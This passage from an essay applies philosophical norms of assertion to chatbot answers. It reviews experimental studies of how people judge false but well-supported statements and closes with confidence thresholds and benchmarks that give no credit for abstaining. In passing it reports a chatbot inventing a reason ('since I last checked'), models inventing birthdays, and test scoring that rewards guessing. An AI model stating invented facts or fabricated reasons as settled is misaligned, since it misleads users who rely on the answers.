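Defenders of the justified-belief norm require more than a high probability of truth. According to Simion, Kvanvig requires as much justification as knowledge does. Smith (2022) argues in *Two accounts of assertion* that high probability alone doesn't justify a belief. If he is right, the norm forbids the unhedged answer that Ruth was not born on 29 February, even at 99.93% confidence.

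Smith's argument relies on what he calls normatively coincident goals, which you can't aim at separately even though you may achieve one without the other. For example, a runner who can't affect her rivals' performance would do the same things whether her goal was to win in the fastest possible time or to finish in the fastest possible time. Smith thinks knowledge and justified belief are related in this way.

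Cases of justified belief without knowledge support Smith's view. Suppose you see a dog disguised as a sheep and conclude that there is a sheep in the meadow. There is one, but it is hidden behind a hill. Your belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. You couldn't have aimed for this result, because if you had arranged the scene yourself, you would have known about the hidden sheep. By contrast, you can set out to believe, purely on the basis of the odds, that a lottery ticket lost. If this belief were justified, you could aim at justification without aiming at knowledge, so Smith concludes that it isn't justified.

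If the two goals coincide, trying to follow the knowledge norm is the same activity as trying to follow the justified-belief norm. A developer would therefore train a system the same way under either norm, and her choice of norm would affect only how she graded the library answer afterwards.

Igor Douven, who requires a claim to be "rationally credible" for the speaker, reaches the same conclusion about lotteries by another route, as Smith reports. His argument goes roughly as follows:

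1. Suppose the odds make it rationally credible that any given ticket lost.
2. The odds are the same for every ticket, so this is rationally credible of each one.
3. If several claims are each rationally credible, so is their combination.
4. It would then be rationally credible that every ticket lost, although everyone knows that one of them won.

Douven keeps the third step and rejects the first. But the third step gives the weaker norm the same problem that Williamson faced with the batch of 100 answers. If each answer is rationally credible, so is the claim that all of them are true, even though that claim is unlikely.

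Smith also explains Moore's paradox without requiring knowledge for assertion. He proposes that "I don't know that it's raining" is a defeater for the belief that it's raining, meaning information that undermines your grounds for it. If so, nobody could justifiably believe both halves of "It's raining but I don't know that it's raining." If a language model gives different dates for Paul Amsel's birthday on different attempts, the inconsistency could also be a defeater, undermining any justification for stating one of them.

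### Reasons and reliability

To apply the justified-belief norm to a language model, we need to decide what could justify its answers. Internalists about justification require the believer to have access to her reasons. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, require only that the belief come from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can meet the reliabilist requirement without knowing anything about how eyes work.

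Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models can be justified by relying on a reliable process, but not by understanding why a claim is true. He illustrates the difference with the mathematical claim that there are infinities of different sizes. A person who understands the proof can see why the claim is true, while one who accepts it on a mathematician's word relies on a process that is usually right. Hila thinks models are always in the second person's position. They pass on information that people have already checked, so they are only as good as the texts people have given them, and they can't reflect on why that information is well-founded.

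Parts of this argument are too strong. Hila says that models can't evaluate evidence, but a chatbot with a search tool can compare two pages and prefer the more recent one. Models can also write out proofs that readers can check. The harder problem is whether the reasons a model gives are the reasons for its answer. A chatbot asked why the symbol for gold is Au can reply that it comes from *aurum*, the Latin word for gold. This is a good reason, but the model might have answered "Au" without it. ChatGPT's remark that a link might have changed "since I last checked" also sounded like a reason, but ChatGPT had made it up.

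A strict internalist norm would also forbid much of what people say. Most people who state Pythagoras' theorem, for example, couldn't prove it. Hila allows for this because he thinks people have to divide intellectual work. Commuters can cross a bridge without checking the engineers' calculations. But he also thinks people must apply the highest standards in their own area of expertise and keep evaluating the sources they rely on elsewhere.

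A similar division is possible between a model and its developer. The model supplies a reliable process, and the developer reflects on that process by testing it and finding out where it fails. On this reading, an answer can be justified even if the model can't explain why, as long as somebody has good grounds for trusting that kind of answer from it. A developer who has never tested how the model handles birthdays, for example, hasn't done the reflection needed to justify its answers about them.

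### How reliable is a single answer?

Reliability is a property of a process, and we can describe the process behind any answer more or less broadly. We could describe the process behind the library answer as the chatbot answering questions, answering questions about opening times, or reading an institution's own website. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. It resembles the reference-class problem in statistics, where the probability we assign to an event depends on the group in which we put it.

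Suppose a developer checks 1,000 answers from a chatbot and finds the following. The figures are invented.

| Group of answers | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Opening times | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Opening times from the institution's own page | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Opening times from other pages | 20 | 3 | 15% |

If justification requires 85% accuracy, the library answer is justified when grouped with all the chatbot's answers, unjustified when grouped with its answers about opening times, and justified again when grouped with its answers taken from the institution's own page. If we narrowed the group until it contained only this answer, the group's accuracy would be 0% because the answer is false, and the reliability condition would be equivalent to the truth norm.

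A reasonable compromise is to use the narrowest group of answers that the system or its developer can recognise before giving the answer, and that has enough test results to estimate its accuracy. The first condition excludes "answers from pages that the staff forgot to update", since nobody can tell in advance which pages those are. The second limits how finely we can divide the answers. If 27 of 30 answers are right, the true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 74% and 97%.

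Under this compromise, the library answer belongs with answers taken from the institution's own page, and it is probably justified. The chatbot's 95% overall accuracy never justifies an invented birthday, because the developer can easily recognise questions about private people's birthdays and test them separately.

Grouping answers by the system's own confidence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system has 90% confidence in each of 400 answers, 300 about chemistry and 100 about opening times. If it gets 297 of the chemistry answers and 63 of the opening-time answers right, 360 of the 400 are correct, so the system is perfectly calibrated at 90%. Yet its accuracy is 99% on chemistry and 63% on opening times. A user who asks when the library closes gets no benefit from the system's accuracy about chemistry.

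Internalists avoid one form of this problem because they look at the reasons for the particular claim. But they still have to say how good a reason the library's website provides, which depends on how often such pages are right.

### Asserting what you merely think

All these versions of the norm require substantial support. Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that a speaker may assert what she believes, and that belief requires very little support. In their main example, Liam knows that John is bringing takeaway food and thinks it is 55% likely to be Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, it seems ordinary for Liam to reply, "He'll bring Indian." They think even a probability below one half can be enough. If Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each, a colleague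 who is asked who will win may say, "It'll be Claire."

They support these examples with evidence about how people talk. We commonly invite assertions by asking "What do you think?" and rarely by asking "What are you certain of?" After hearing Liam's answer, we can report that he thinks John will bring Indian food, but it would be odd to report that he is certain of it. If Liam says he doesn't know what John will bring and then offers an answer anyway, it would be absurd to ask him how he knows.

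Their explanation is that speakers want to be informative as well as accurate. Liam could say that John will bring Indian or Chinese food, which is 80% likely, or that he will bring something, which is nearly certain, but these safer answers are less useful. The right balance depends on how much risk of error is acceptable in the conversation, so a witness under oath should be more cautious than Liam.

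Moore's paradox is the obvious difficulty for these norms, since "He'll bring Indian, but I don't know that he will" sounds wrong. Mandelkern and Dorst reply with the example of a game-show contestant who has to say when the Seven Years' War began. She knows only that it was in the 1700s, and the host tells her to guess. She may say, "The war started in 1760," and she may say that she doesn't know whether it did. But she can't say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether the war started in 1760." If each half is permissible on its own, a knowledge norm can't explain what is wrong with the combination.

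They add that "He'll bring Indian, but I'm not completely confident" also sounds wrong, though hardly anyone thinks assertion requires complete confidence. They tentatively suggest that speakers must act as if they were absolutely certain while asserting something, but may admit doubts immediately before or after. They concede that they don't know why such a rule would exist.

Defenders of stronger norms have several replies. People who ask what you think set a minimum for your answer, and you may give a better one. "Thinks" doesn't imply doubt, since journalists use it of researchers reporting well-established results. The game-show answer also seems worse than "My guess is that the war started in 1760," as expected if the plain sentence signals knowledge even when everyone knows the speaker has none. If speakers only had to act certain, listeners would have little protection against bad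 information. Some further rule would have to keep up the quality of what people say, and these defenders think it would require knowledge.

The last reply is only partly fair, because Mandelkern and Dorst also have a rule that speakers should say what they believe. But their standard for belief is so weak that the rule would give a chatbot's users little protection. Suppose a model gives 14 March a 2% chance of being Ruth's birthday and divides the rest equally among the other 365 possible dates. Each of those has a chance of about 0.27%, so 14 March is the model's best guess, more than seven times as likely as any other date. In a conversation that tolerates enough risk, the model could assert that date without hedging, although it is 98% likely to be wrong.

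The game show's host and audience know that the contestant is guessing, but a user who asks for Ruth's birthday doesn't know that the chatbot is guessing, and she may want to send a card. Mandelkern and Dorst say that people in a conversation can negotiate how much risk to accept, but this user can't do so because she doesn't know about the risk. So even the weak view gives the chatbot no good reason to state the date plainly unless she has asked for a guess.

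### Saying what you don't believe

The views discussed so far require some kind of belief, which makes them hard to apply to language models. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, drops this requirement. Her norm permits a speaker to assert a claim if it would be reasonable for the speaker to believe it, and if the speaker asserts it at least partly for that reason.

Lackey argues for the reasonable-belief norm with what she calls selfless assertions. In one example, Stella is a devoutly Christian primary school teacher who doesn't believe in evolution, but she recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports it and thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. When she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from an earlier species, *Homo erectus*, she doesn't believe what she says, so she doesn't know it. Yet she seems to have done what a good teacher should do.

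Lee (2017), in *Knowledge Is (Still) the Norm of Assertion*, denies that such examples match ordinary intuitions. One could also reply that Stella's lesson is a proxy assertion, made on behalf of the school or science, so the knowledge that matters is theirs. But if a neighbour rather than a pupil asked her where humans came from, and she put the evidence before her own convictions, her answer would seem equally proper.

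Stella's position seems to resemble that of a language model answering the question about gold. The evidence for the answer is excellent, and whether the speaker believes it doesn't seem to matter. Epistemologists distinguish having justification for a belief from holding the belief justifiably, and Lackey requires only the first. The norm could therefore apply to a model even if models have no beliefs, but its two conditions are harder to apply than they seem.

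It is hard to say for whom the claim must be reasonable under the first condition. Stella doesn't believe in evolution, but she could. If a model can't believe anything, it is unclear what it means for a belief to be reasonable for it. There are three possible substitutes.

- The developer: its staff have probably never seen the Millbrook library's page, so the claim isn't reasonable on the evidence they have. They may still have good evidence that the system reads such pages correctly.
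- The user: she has no evidence about Paul's birthday except the chatbot's answer. If that answer can make the belief reasonable for her, then a trustworthy reputation would be enough to make an invented date permissible.
- An imagined careful reader: she has the information that the system can use, and we ask what it would be reasonable for her to conclude from it.

*Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017) takes a related approach to human speakers. It argues that the norm of informative assertion concerns what the speaker helps her audience to believe, and doesn't require the claim to be reasonable for her to believe. This norm suits a chatbot's purpose well, but the invented birthday shows why the audience's belief needs support from outside the answer.

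The imagined reader is the best of the three substitutes. She would accept the library's closing time from the website and would refuse to give a date for either of the Amsels. If the user mentions a notice on the library's door about new Saturday hours, the reader would take that into account too, and a plain "5 p.m." would no longer be reasonable. But we have to limit her to information that the system can use. An old newsletter in the training text may mention Ruth's birthday, but it doesn't help the model if the model can't retrieve the date.

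The second condition requires the speaker to assert something because it is reasonable for them to believe it. Stella meets this condition because she would teach something else if the evidence supported it. For a chatbot, altering the source shows whether its answer depends on what a page says, but that dependence isn't quite enough to meet the condition, because a system can copy a closing time from a page without responding to whether the page is a good reason to believe it.

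A developer could test for the difference with two versions of the library's page. Both say that the library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays, but one has this week's date and the other is headed "Opening hours for 2019". A system that responds to reasons would answer plainly from the first, but would look further or mention the date when given the second. If a system answers "5 p.m." in the same way both times, its answer depends on the text but not on the quality of the evidence, so it would fail Lackey's second condition even when the page was current. A system could pass this test without having beliefs, so a language model could meet the condition.

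### When good support isn't enough

Lackey later described cases where a speaker knows something and still shouldn't flatly assert it. In one, a reliable colleague has reviewed a patient's test results but has time to tell the patient's oncologist only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. The oncologist now knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks the oncologist shouldn't simply tell the patient that he has cancer. The oncologist's knowledge is second-hand, and it is isolated, because she knows almost nothing else about his case and couldn't explain the diagnosis if he asked.

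Such cases count against the view that satisfying the norm is enough to make an assertion proper. Smith interprets both the knowledge norm and the justified-belief norm as sufficient, and acknowledges that objections of this kind apply to both. Lackey's own norm has the same problem if we also read it as sufficient, since it is reasonable for the oncologist to believe her colleague. A defender could answer that the oncologist breaks a rule of medicine, not of assertion. The patient would have less reason to complain if a receptionist read him the same result and said that the doctor would explain it.

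A chatbot's knowledge of a case can be just as isolated, but its users are less likely to notice. It may find a diagnosis in one line of a discharge letter and have no access to the scans. If the patient questions the oncologist, she has to admit that she hasn't seen the results. A chatbot can write several fluent paragraphs about what the scans must have shown, and these may have no basis in the patient's case. A developer who wants the system to state such a diagnosis plainly should therefore check how it answers follow-up questions.

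### Standards that change with the conversation

The cases of the oncologist and the receptionist suggest that the support a speaker needs for an assertion depends on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to develop this idea. Some philosophers think different norms apply in different contexts. Others think a single norm sometimes requires knowledge and sometimes only justified belief. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon think the kind of support can vary as well as the amount, and that some assertions require the speaker to understand a matter as well as know it. On their view, the oncologist would lack the required understanding.

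Sanford Goldberg treats knowledge as the default standard but allows a lower one when everyone can see that knowledge is hard to get. Philosophers and scientists, for example, regularly state views that their colleagues dispute, and nobody is misled. Mikkel Gerken also lets the standard vary with context. Rachel McKinnon requires reasons that support the claim, and the context determines how good they must be. Patrick Greenough goes further and makes the relevant norm relative to a perspective.

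Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have applied a similar idea to conversational AI, arguing that the ideals for a system's speech depend on the domain of conversation, such as scientific discussion, democratic debate or creative storytelling. A system that helps with a story shouldn't interrupt it to check facts, but one that summarises research should keep to the evidence. This approach works best when a product has one purpose, because a general-purpose chatbot may move from a story to a medical question within a few sentences and has to recognise the change.

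Turri holds that the standard for assertion is always knowledge, but that people perform different acts in different contexts. On his account, the game-show contestant is conjecturing. For a developer, it makes little difference whether the standard or the act changes. If a user says, "Just give me a rough guess at the population of Millbrook," the chatbot may answer "About 12,000," whether we call this a conjecture or an assertion under a lower standard.

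Context-sensitive views are risky when the speaker alone decides what the context is. A developer could defend any invented answer by saying that conversations with chatbots are casual. Goldberg's view guards against this, because the standard falls only when the lack of knowledge is apparent to both sides. A request for a guess lowers the standard, and so does a question about next year's weather, since nobody expects certainty about that. A question about Paul's birthday doesn't lower it, because his family knows the date and the user has no reason to expect that the chatbot doesn't. The developer can raise the standard without telling the user, for instance for medical questions, but shouldn't lower it without making sure that she understands.

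### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that the users wanted facts and hadn't asked for a guess. For norms that require belief, a model counts as believing a claim if its answers treat the claim as settled, in the sense used for the knowledge norm. For reasonable belief, the table uses the imagined careful reader and assumes that the system responds to the quality of its evidence. The weak-belief row follows Mandelkern and Dorst, and the user's purpose determines how much risk is acceptable.

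| Norm | Gold | Library | Ruth's birthday | Paul's birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Permitted | Breach | Permitted | Breach |
| Belief | Permitted | Permitted | Breach | Breach |
| Knowledge | Permitted | Breach, probably excused | Breach | Breach |
| Justified belief, requiring accessible reasons | Doubtful | Permitted | Breach | Breach |
| Justified belief, requiring reliability | Permitted | Permitted if official pages are accurate enough | Breach | Breach |
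| Reasonable belief | Permitted | Permitted | Breach | Breach |
| Weak belief | Permitted | Permitted | Breach | Breach |
| Context-sensitive | Permitted | Depends on what the user needs | Breach | Breach |

Only the truth norm permits stating Ruth's birthday, and none of the norms permits stating Paul's. A developer can therefore decide to withhold both dates without settling the philosophical dispute. The gold answer is in doubt only if the speaker must have access to her own reasons.

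The main disagreement is over the library answer, where the norms differ on who bears the risk that a good source is wrong. Under the knowledge norm the speaker does, since she has broken a rule even if nobody blames her, whereas the justified-belief and reasonable-belief norms leave the risk with the listener, because a speaker who relied on the website did everything they require. The user standing outside the locked library may prefer the knowledge norm. But if the chatbot stated closing times only when no page could be out of date, it would never tell her when any library closes.

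## Comparing the norms with what people expect of speakers and chatbots

The philosophers who disagree about the library answer have mostly relied on their own sense of what speakers may say. Since 2013, experimenters have put similar cases to ordinary people. They give each participant a short story, called a vignette, and ask whether its main character should make a certain statement. In the most useful stories, as in the library case, the speaker has good evidence for something false.

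### Maria's watch

In *The test of truth*, Turri told participants about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Half the participants then read that the inventory was right, and the other half read that this was one of the rare cases where it was wrong. All of them then answered yes or no when asked whether Maria "should" say that she owned one. According to Graham, over 80% said no when the inventory was wrong, compared with 3% when it was right. Turri repeated the experiment with 210 people in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2021), where 19% said yes when the inventory was wrong and 93% when it was right.

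In *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*, Turri reports that the pattern held whether a curious neighbour or a federal prosecutor asked the question. When participants could choose Maria's words and the inventory was wrong, they most often had her say that she "probably" owned the watch.

These results favour a norm that requires truth. Turri used other stories to test whether people also expect speakers to have knowledge. In one, an employee asks Mallory, who manages a farmers' market, whether avocados contain vitamin K. Nearly all participants thought she should say that they do in the version where she knows it, and almost none thought so in the version where she doesn't. In another story, the authorities have wrongly declared the water at a beach unsafe. Alicia examines the water and, depending on the version, thinks, is certain or knows that it is safe. Participants tended to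 agree that she should tell other people it is safe when she knows it, but not when she only thinks it or is certain of it.

Neither story clearly separates knowledge from justified belief. If Mallory doesn't know whether avocados contain vitamin K, she probably has no good evidence that they do. Alicia's certainty also seems poorly justified if she has only looked at the water and there is an official warning against swimming in it.

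Turri also tested Lackey's example of Stella, the teacher who doesn't believe in evolution. Participants agreed that she should teach it, but they also judged that she believed it and knew it. So they, at least, didn't see her as someone who properly asserts what she doesn't believe.

### A stopped clock and a departure gate

*The norm of assertion* (Kneer, 2018) reports four experiments that suggest the norm is justified belief. In the first, with 337 participants, June is at a station when a friend asks her the time over the phone. The platform clock shows 5:30, but in one version it stopped weeks ago and the time is really 4:18. Among participants who read that version, 65% of those asked whether June should say that it was 5:30 said yes, as did 85% of those asked whether this was "permitted" or "appropriate". Almost nobody thought the statement was true.

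The second experiment had 350 participants and used a story about a man named Bob, whose friend Jill drove a Buick for years but now drives a Mercedes. Bob doesn't know she changed cars, and his wife asks him what kind of car Jill drives. Only 14% of participants thought Bob knew that the car was American, but 65% thought he should say it was, and 90% thought saying so would be appropriate.

The third experiment asked 297 people about Julie, who thinks there is yoghurt in her fridge. In one version, she has bought sour cream by mistake. Participants rated whether she should say that there was yoghurt, or whether it would be appropriate to say so. In every version, these ratings were close to their ratings of whether her belief was justified. Their ratings of truth and knowledge matched less well.

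The last experiment, with 149 participants, tested whether belief without justification is enough for assertion. A woman at an airport asks Carlos for the gate of the flight to Paris, and he tells her it is gate 24. When he had read this on the departures screen, 93% approved of his answer. When he couldn't find the flight and had only a hunch, 16% approved, even though 85% thought he believed what he said. This counts strongly against the belief norm, but it doesn't help us choose between knowledge and justified belief, because Carlos presumably knows the gate if he has read it on the screen.

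*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) reports two similar studies that recruited 1,091 people in total. In the car story, which 461 people were included in the analysis of, 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese still thought Bob should say that Jill's car was American after she had changed to a German one. In the gate story, with 575 people, 96% to 99% in each country approved of Carlos's answer when he had read the screen, and 2% to 12% approved when he had a hunch.

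### The dispute over "should"

Reuter and Brössel argue in *No Knowledge Required* that Turri's question has two meanings, because "should" can express either an obligation or what would serve someone's purpose. In their example, a person puts an object in a container and leaves the room, and someone else then moves it. The natural answer to whether she should look in the original container when she returns is no, because the object isn't there, but she would break no rule by looking. Similarly, participants may have meant only that Maria wants to tell her guest the truth and would fail to do so.

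In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) tested this by asking participants what they had meant. Graham reports that 180 of 202 people (89%) gave Turri's answer that Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch. Half of the 180 then had to choose between two explanations. About 64% of this half chose the explanation that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth, even if she broke no rule, and about 35% thought she would also break a rule.

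Marsili and Wiegmann then changed the story so that Maria had already made the statement. It was too late for advice, so participants were more likely to judge her conduct. The researchers asked some of the 200 participants whether she should have made the statement and the others whether she should not have, and 155 gave the answer that defended her. Reuter and Brössel found a similar reversal when they asked whether Maria was "permitted" to make the statement.

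Turri disputes these criticisms. In one study, participants rated statements for truth, morality, rationality, politeness and legality, and Turri found that truth best predicted whether they thought someone should make the statement. But participants may still have taken "should" to concern the speaker's purpose. Maria is perfectly rational to trust her inventory, but she still fails to tell her guest the truth.

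Turri's criticism of Kneer is stronger. In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri points out that Kneer offered plain yes-or-no answers about what Bob should say, but made participants choose between "really knows" and "merely believes" when asked about his knowledge. Such contrasts make people less willing to attribute knowledge. Turri gave 201 people the car story with the same kind of options for both questions, and 185 passed a comprehension check. When the statement was false and the options were plain, 93% thought Bob should make it and 60% thought he knew it. With contrasting options, 22% thought he "actually should" make it and 2% thought he "actually knows" it.

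The table compares results for statements that are well supported but false.

| Story | Question or answer options | Study | Share who allowed the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Should Maria tell her guest? | Turri | 19% |
| Watch | Should Maria tell her guest? | Marsili and Wiegmann | 11% |
| Watch | Should she have told her guest, or should she not have? | Marsili and Wiegmann | 78% |
| Watch | Should Maria tell her guest? | Reuter and Brössel | 19% |
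| Watch | Is she permitted to tell her guest? | Reuter and Brössel | 77% |
| Clock | Should June say it? | Kneer | 65% |
| Clock | Is it permitted or appropriate? | Kneer | 85% |
| Car | Should Bob say it? | Kneer, three countries | 75–83% |
| Car | "Should" or "should not" | Turri | 93% |
| Car | "Actually should" or "only thinks he should" | Turri | 22% |

Turri's results weaken Kneer's case against the knowledge norm, because many people who allow Bob's statement also think he knows it when the answer options are plain. They don't answer the evidence against the truth norm, because the 93% came from people who had passed the comprehension check and so understood that Jill's car wasn't American. The phrase "actually should" may also encourage the purpose reading that Marsili and Wiegmann warn about.

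The ambiguity of "should" can't explain everything. With a plain "should" question, fewer than 20% allowed Maria's statement, but most allowed June's and Bob's. Something in the stories must also affect how people understand the question, and these experiments don't isolate it. Reuter and Brössel suspected that the remark that Maria's inventory isn't perfect was responsible, but Turri removed the remark for half the participants in the 2021 replication, and removing it made no difference.

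### Permission or excuse

Defenders of the knowledge norm could reply that participants were merely excusing the false statements. People do confuse permission with excuse. In a study by Turri and Peter Blouw, which Graham describes, Doreen drives at 65 miles per hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic's mistake has made her speedometer read 55. Only about half the participants agreed that she was doing anything incorrect. When they could answer that she had broken a rule inadvertently, well over 90% gave that answer.

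Marsili and Wiegmann gave the 155 people who had defended Maria the same opportunity. Only 16 said she had broken a rule inadvertently, and 139 said she had broken none because she had the best reasons to believe what she said. This result isn't decisive, because only the second option mentioned Maria's good reasons.

A later version with more evenly worded options gave a less one-sided result. In it, 76% of participants judged Maria's statement permissible. Of these, 74% thought she had done the right thing by answering on her evidence, while 26% thought she was responsible for telling the truth but had an excuse. So about 56% of all participants clearly sided with the justified-belief norm, and about 20% with the view that Maria had an excuse. The remaining 24% thought she shouldn't have made the statement, but most of them gave her purpose as the reason.

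In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili cite experiments by Pozzi and Mazzarella in which people who confidently said something false kept their credibility if they had good grounds, while those who were right without good grounds lost some. If the same applied to chatbots, a user who discovered that a chatbot had guessed Ruth Amsel's birthday would trust it less, even though the date was correct.

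Turri also asked 399 people whether Maria's evidence justified her in saying or thinking that she had the watch. When given plain answer options, 98% thought it justified her in saying so if the inventory was right, but only 40% did if it was wrong. Many people therefore seem to let the outcome affect their view of the evidence. Someone who agrees that speakers need "justification" may have a stricter standard in mind than the philosophers who defend the justified-belief norm.

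The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Turri calls knowledge "a central norm" of assertion rather than the only one, and compares it with the rule that you should give to charity, which you don't break by giving nothing today. Kneer and Marsili accept that truth matters, but they think it determines whether an assertion succeeds, not whether the speaker was permitted to make it. On their view, a false but well-supported answer about the library could be permissible and still unsuccessful.

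### Asking a chatbot for the gate

Kneer now leads a project on what people expect from conversations with AI. The University of Graz describes a preliminary study with more than 3,000 participants, who imagined asking at an airport counter for the gate of their flight to Paris. The answer was "Gate 42". The university gives these results:

| What lay behind the answer | From a person | From a chatbot |
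|---|---|---|
| A guess, which was wrong | Most people disliked it | Unsuccessful |
| The flight's usual gate, which was wrong this time | Successful | Unsuccessful |
| A guess, which was right by luck | Most people disliked it | No separate result |
| Knowledge of the gate | Successful | Successful |

The university's account omits percentages, the wording of the question about chatbots, what participants were told about the chatbot's sources, and whether the same people judged both kinds of speaker. Readers therefore can't use it to check how large the difference was or what caused it. *NIHAI*, a page by HERA, the European research funder that supports the project, lists the studies comparing chatbots with human speakers as ongoing, with papers in preparation.

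The missing result for lucky guesses matters for the Amsels. If people accept a correct guess from a chatbot, they are applying something like the truth norm, and the answer about Ruth's birthday passes. If they reject it, their standard is closer to knowledge, and that answer fails, as does the one about Paul's. The university's statement that people accept only "factually correct and truthful information" from a chatbot is consistent with either standard.

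It is also unclear what participants meant by "successful". A traveller sent to the wrong gate has not got what she needed, whether a person or a chatbot sent her, so participants who reportedly called a person's wrong answer successful must have been judging whether the person had acted reasonably. They may have judged the chatbot only by whether it gave the right gate. In that case, the study compared two kinds of judgment, and people might still say that the chatbot was permitted to give its answer.

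### Why people might be stricter with chatbots

If fuller results confirm the difference, one explanation is that people apply a stricter norm to machines. This has some precedent outside assertion. According to HERA, Kneer and Viehoff found in 2025 that participants facing difficult trade-offs were more likely to want an AI system to choose the fair option, even if another option would do more good overall.

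Another explanation is that people expect machines to have better information. A clerk who remembers that the flight normally leaves from gate 42 has a fairly good reason for her answer. A chatbot at an airport could presumably check today's list, so knowing the usual gate is a poor reason for it to give the same answer. Participants could be applying the justified-belief norm to both speakers and still judge them differently. Those who believe that machines don't make mistakes might take any wrong answer as a sign that the chatbot had malfunctioned.

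People may also be judging the chatbot as a product. When a departures board shows the wrong gate, travellers want it repaired and don't ask whether it had good reasons. If people think of chatbots this way, they are applying a reliability standard rather than a norm of assertion, and their complaint is against whoever runs the system.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling participants that the clerk and the chatbot use the same information and each get 95 gates out of 100 right. If people then judged them alike, the difference would have come from beliefs about what machines can do. If they were still stricter with the chatbot, researchers could add a faulty departures board and ask whether the clerk, the chatbot and the board had each broken a rule or only given a wrong result. People who think of the chatbot as a product should judge it as they judge the board.

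According to HERA, Kneer, Loi and Christen's preprint *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction* compares people's trust in an AI system with their trust in an equally able human expert. This shows whether people trust the system too much or too little for its ability. The researchers found that this varies significantly by domain, and that people assign responsibility and blame in systematic ways. Even a reliable result about airport gates might therefore not apply to medical questions.

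The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* lists other factors the project plans to examine, including the system's role, the stakes and how far people think of the system as having a mind. If people judged a chatbot more strictly the more they thought of it as having a mind, this would be hard to explain by comparing chatbots with departures boards.

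### Using the results to choose a standard

The clearest lesson for a developer is that people tend to dislike guesses. Few people approved when Carlos named a gate on a hunch, and in Graz most people disliked even a guess that turned out to be right. These findings support withholding both of the Amsels' birthdays, at least if people expect no less of chatbots than of other people.

The results are less helpful for the library answer, because participants know whether the inventory is right and Maria doesn't. They can approve of her statement when the inventory is right and reject it when the inventory is wrong, but she has the same evidence in both cases. A chatbot that reads the library's website is in her position, so it couldn't act on these verdicts.

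To find out what people want from a chatbot that cannot guarantee the truth of its answers, researchers would have to ask them about policies for when it should answer. For example, one chatbot might answer 100 questions about opening times and get 90 right, while another answers only 40 of them and gets 39 right. Someone who condemns every wrong answer might still prefer the first chatbot, because it gives her 51 more correct answers.

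Even if a clear majority of people agreed on a standard for chatbots, that wouldn't settle whether developers should adopt it. Reuter and Brössel distinguish the norms a society has from the norms it should have, and their experiments concern the first kind. What people expect of chatbots may also depend on mistaken beliefs about how they work. If people think chatbots always look things up, correcting that belief could change what they expect. And if users got so used to chatbots inventing birthdays that they stopped complaining, someone who relied on an invented date and sent a card on the wrong day would still have been misled.

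A developer can't ignore expectations, though, because they affect what a plain answer conveys. If travellers assume that an airport chatbot has checked today's list, "Gate 42" conveys more from the chatbot than from a clerk who might be relying on memory. A chatbot that has only the usual gate on record should therefore say so, even if a clerk could reasonably leave that out.

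## Setting a confidence threshold for plain answers

Nearly all the norms forbid a plain answer about either of the Amsels' birthdays, but a developer can't examine every question that closely, so she needs a policy that the system can apply to questions nobody has looked at in advance. The simplest policy is a threshold, where the system gives a plain answer only if its confidence in the claim is above a set percentage, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. It could also hedge, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with only two options.

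Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, and its confidence in its best answer takes one of four values. The figures are invented. If the chatbot is calibrated, it can expect these results:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 588 | 12 |
| 85% | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| 60% | 160 | 96 | 64 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 864 | 136 |

A chatbot that answers everything plainly will make 136 errors. A threshold reduces that number, but it also withholds answers that would have been right:

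| Threshold | Plain answers | Wrong | Share wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 136 | 13.6% | 0 |
| 50% | 960 | 106 | 11.0% | 10 |
| 75% | 800 | 42 | 5.3% | 106 |
| 90% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 276 |

Far fewer plain answers are wrong than the threshold allows, because the chatbot's confidence in most of them is well above it. With a threshold of 50%, a developer could truthfully advertise that 89% of the chatbot's plain answers are right. But 160 of those answers have only a 60% chance of being right, and a user who receives one can't tell that its chance is that low.

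### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models reward having no confidence threshold, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers. In the example, guessing on the 40 questions at 25% confidence earns about 10 points, and abstaining earns none. Even a random date for Paul Amsel's birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point.

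"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

This scoring can rank a less trustworthy model above a more trustworthy one. In their later paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Since developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and models, Kalai and colleagues think the scores help hallucinations persist. They doubt that a few specialised hallucination tests can outweigh all the tests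 that reward guessing.

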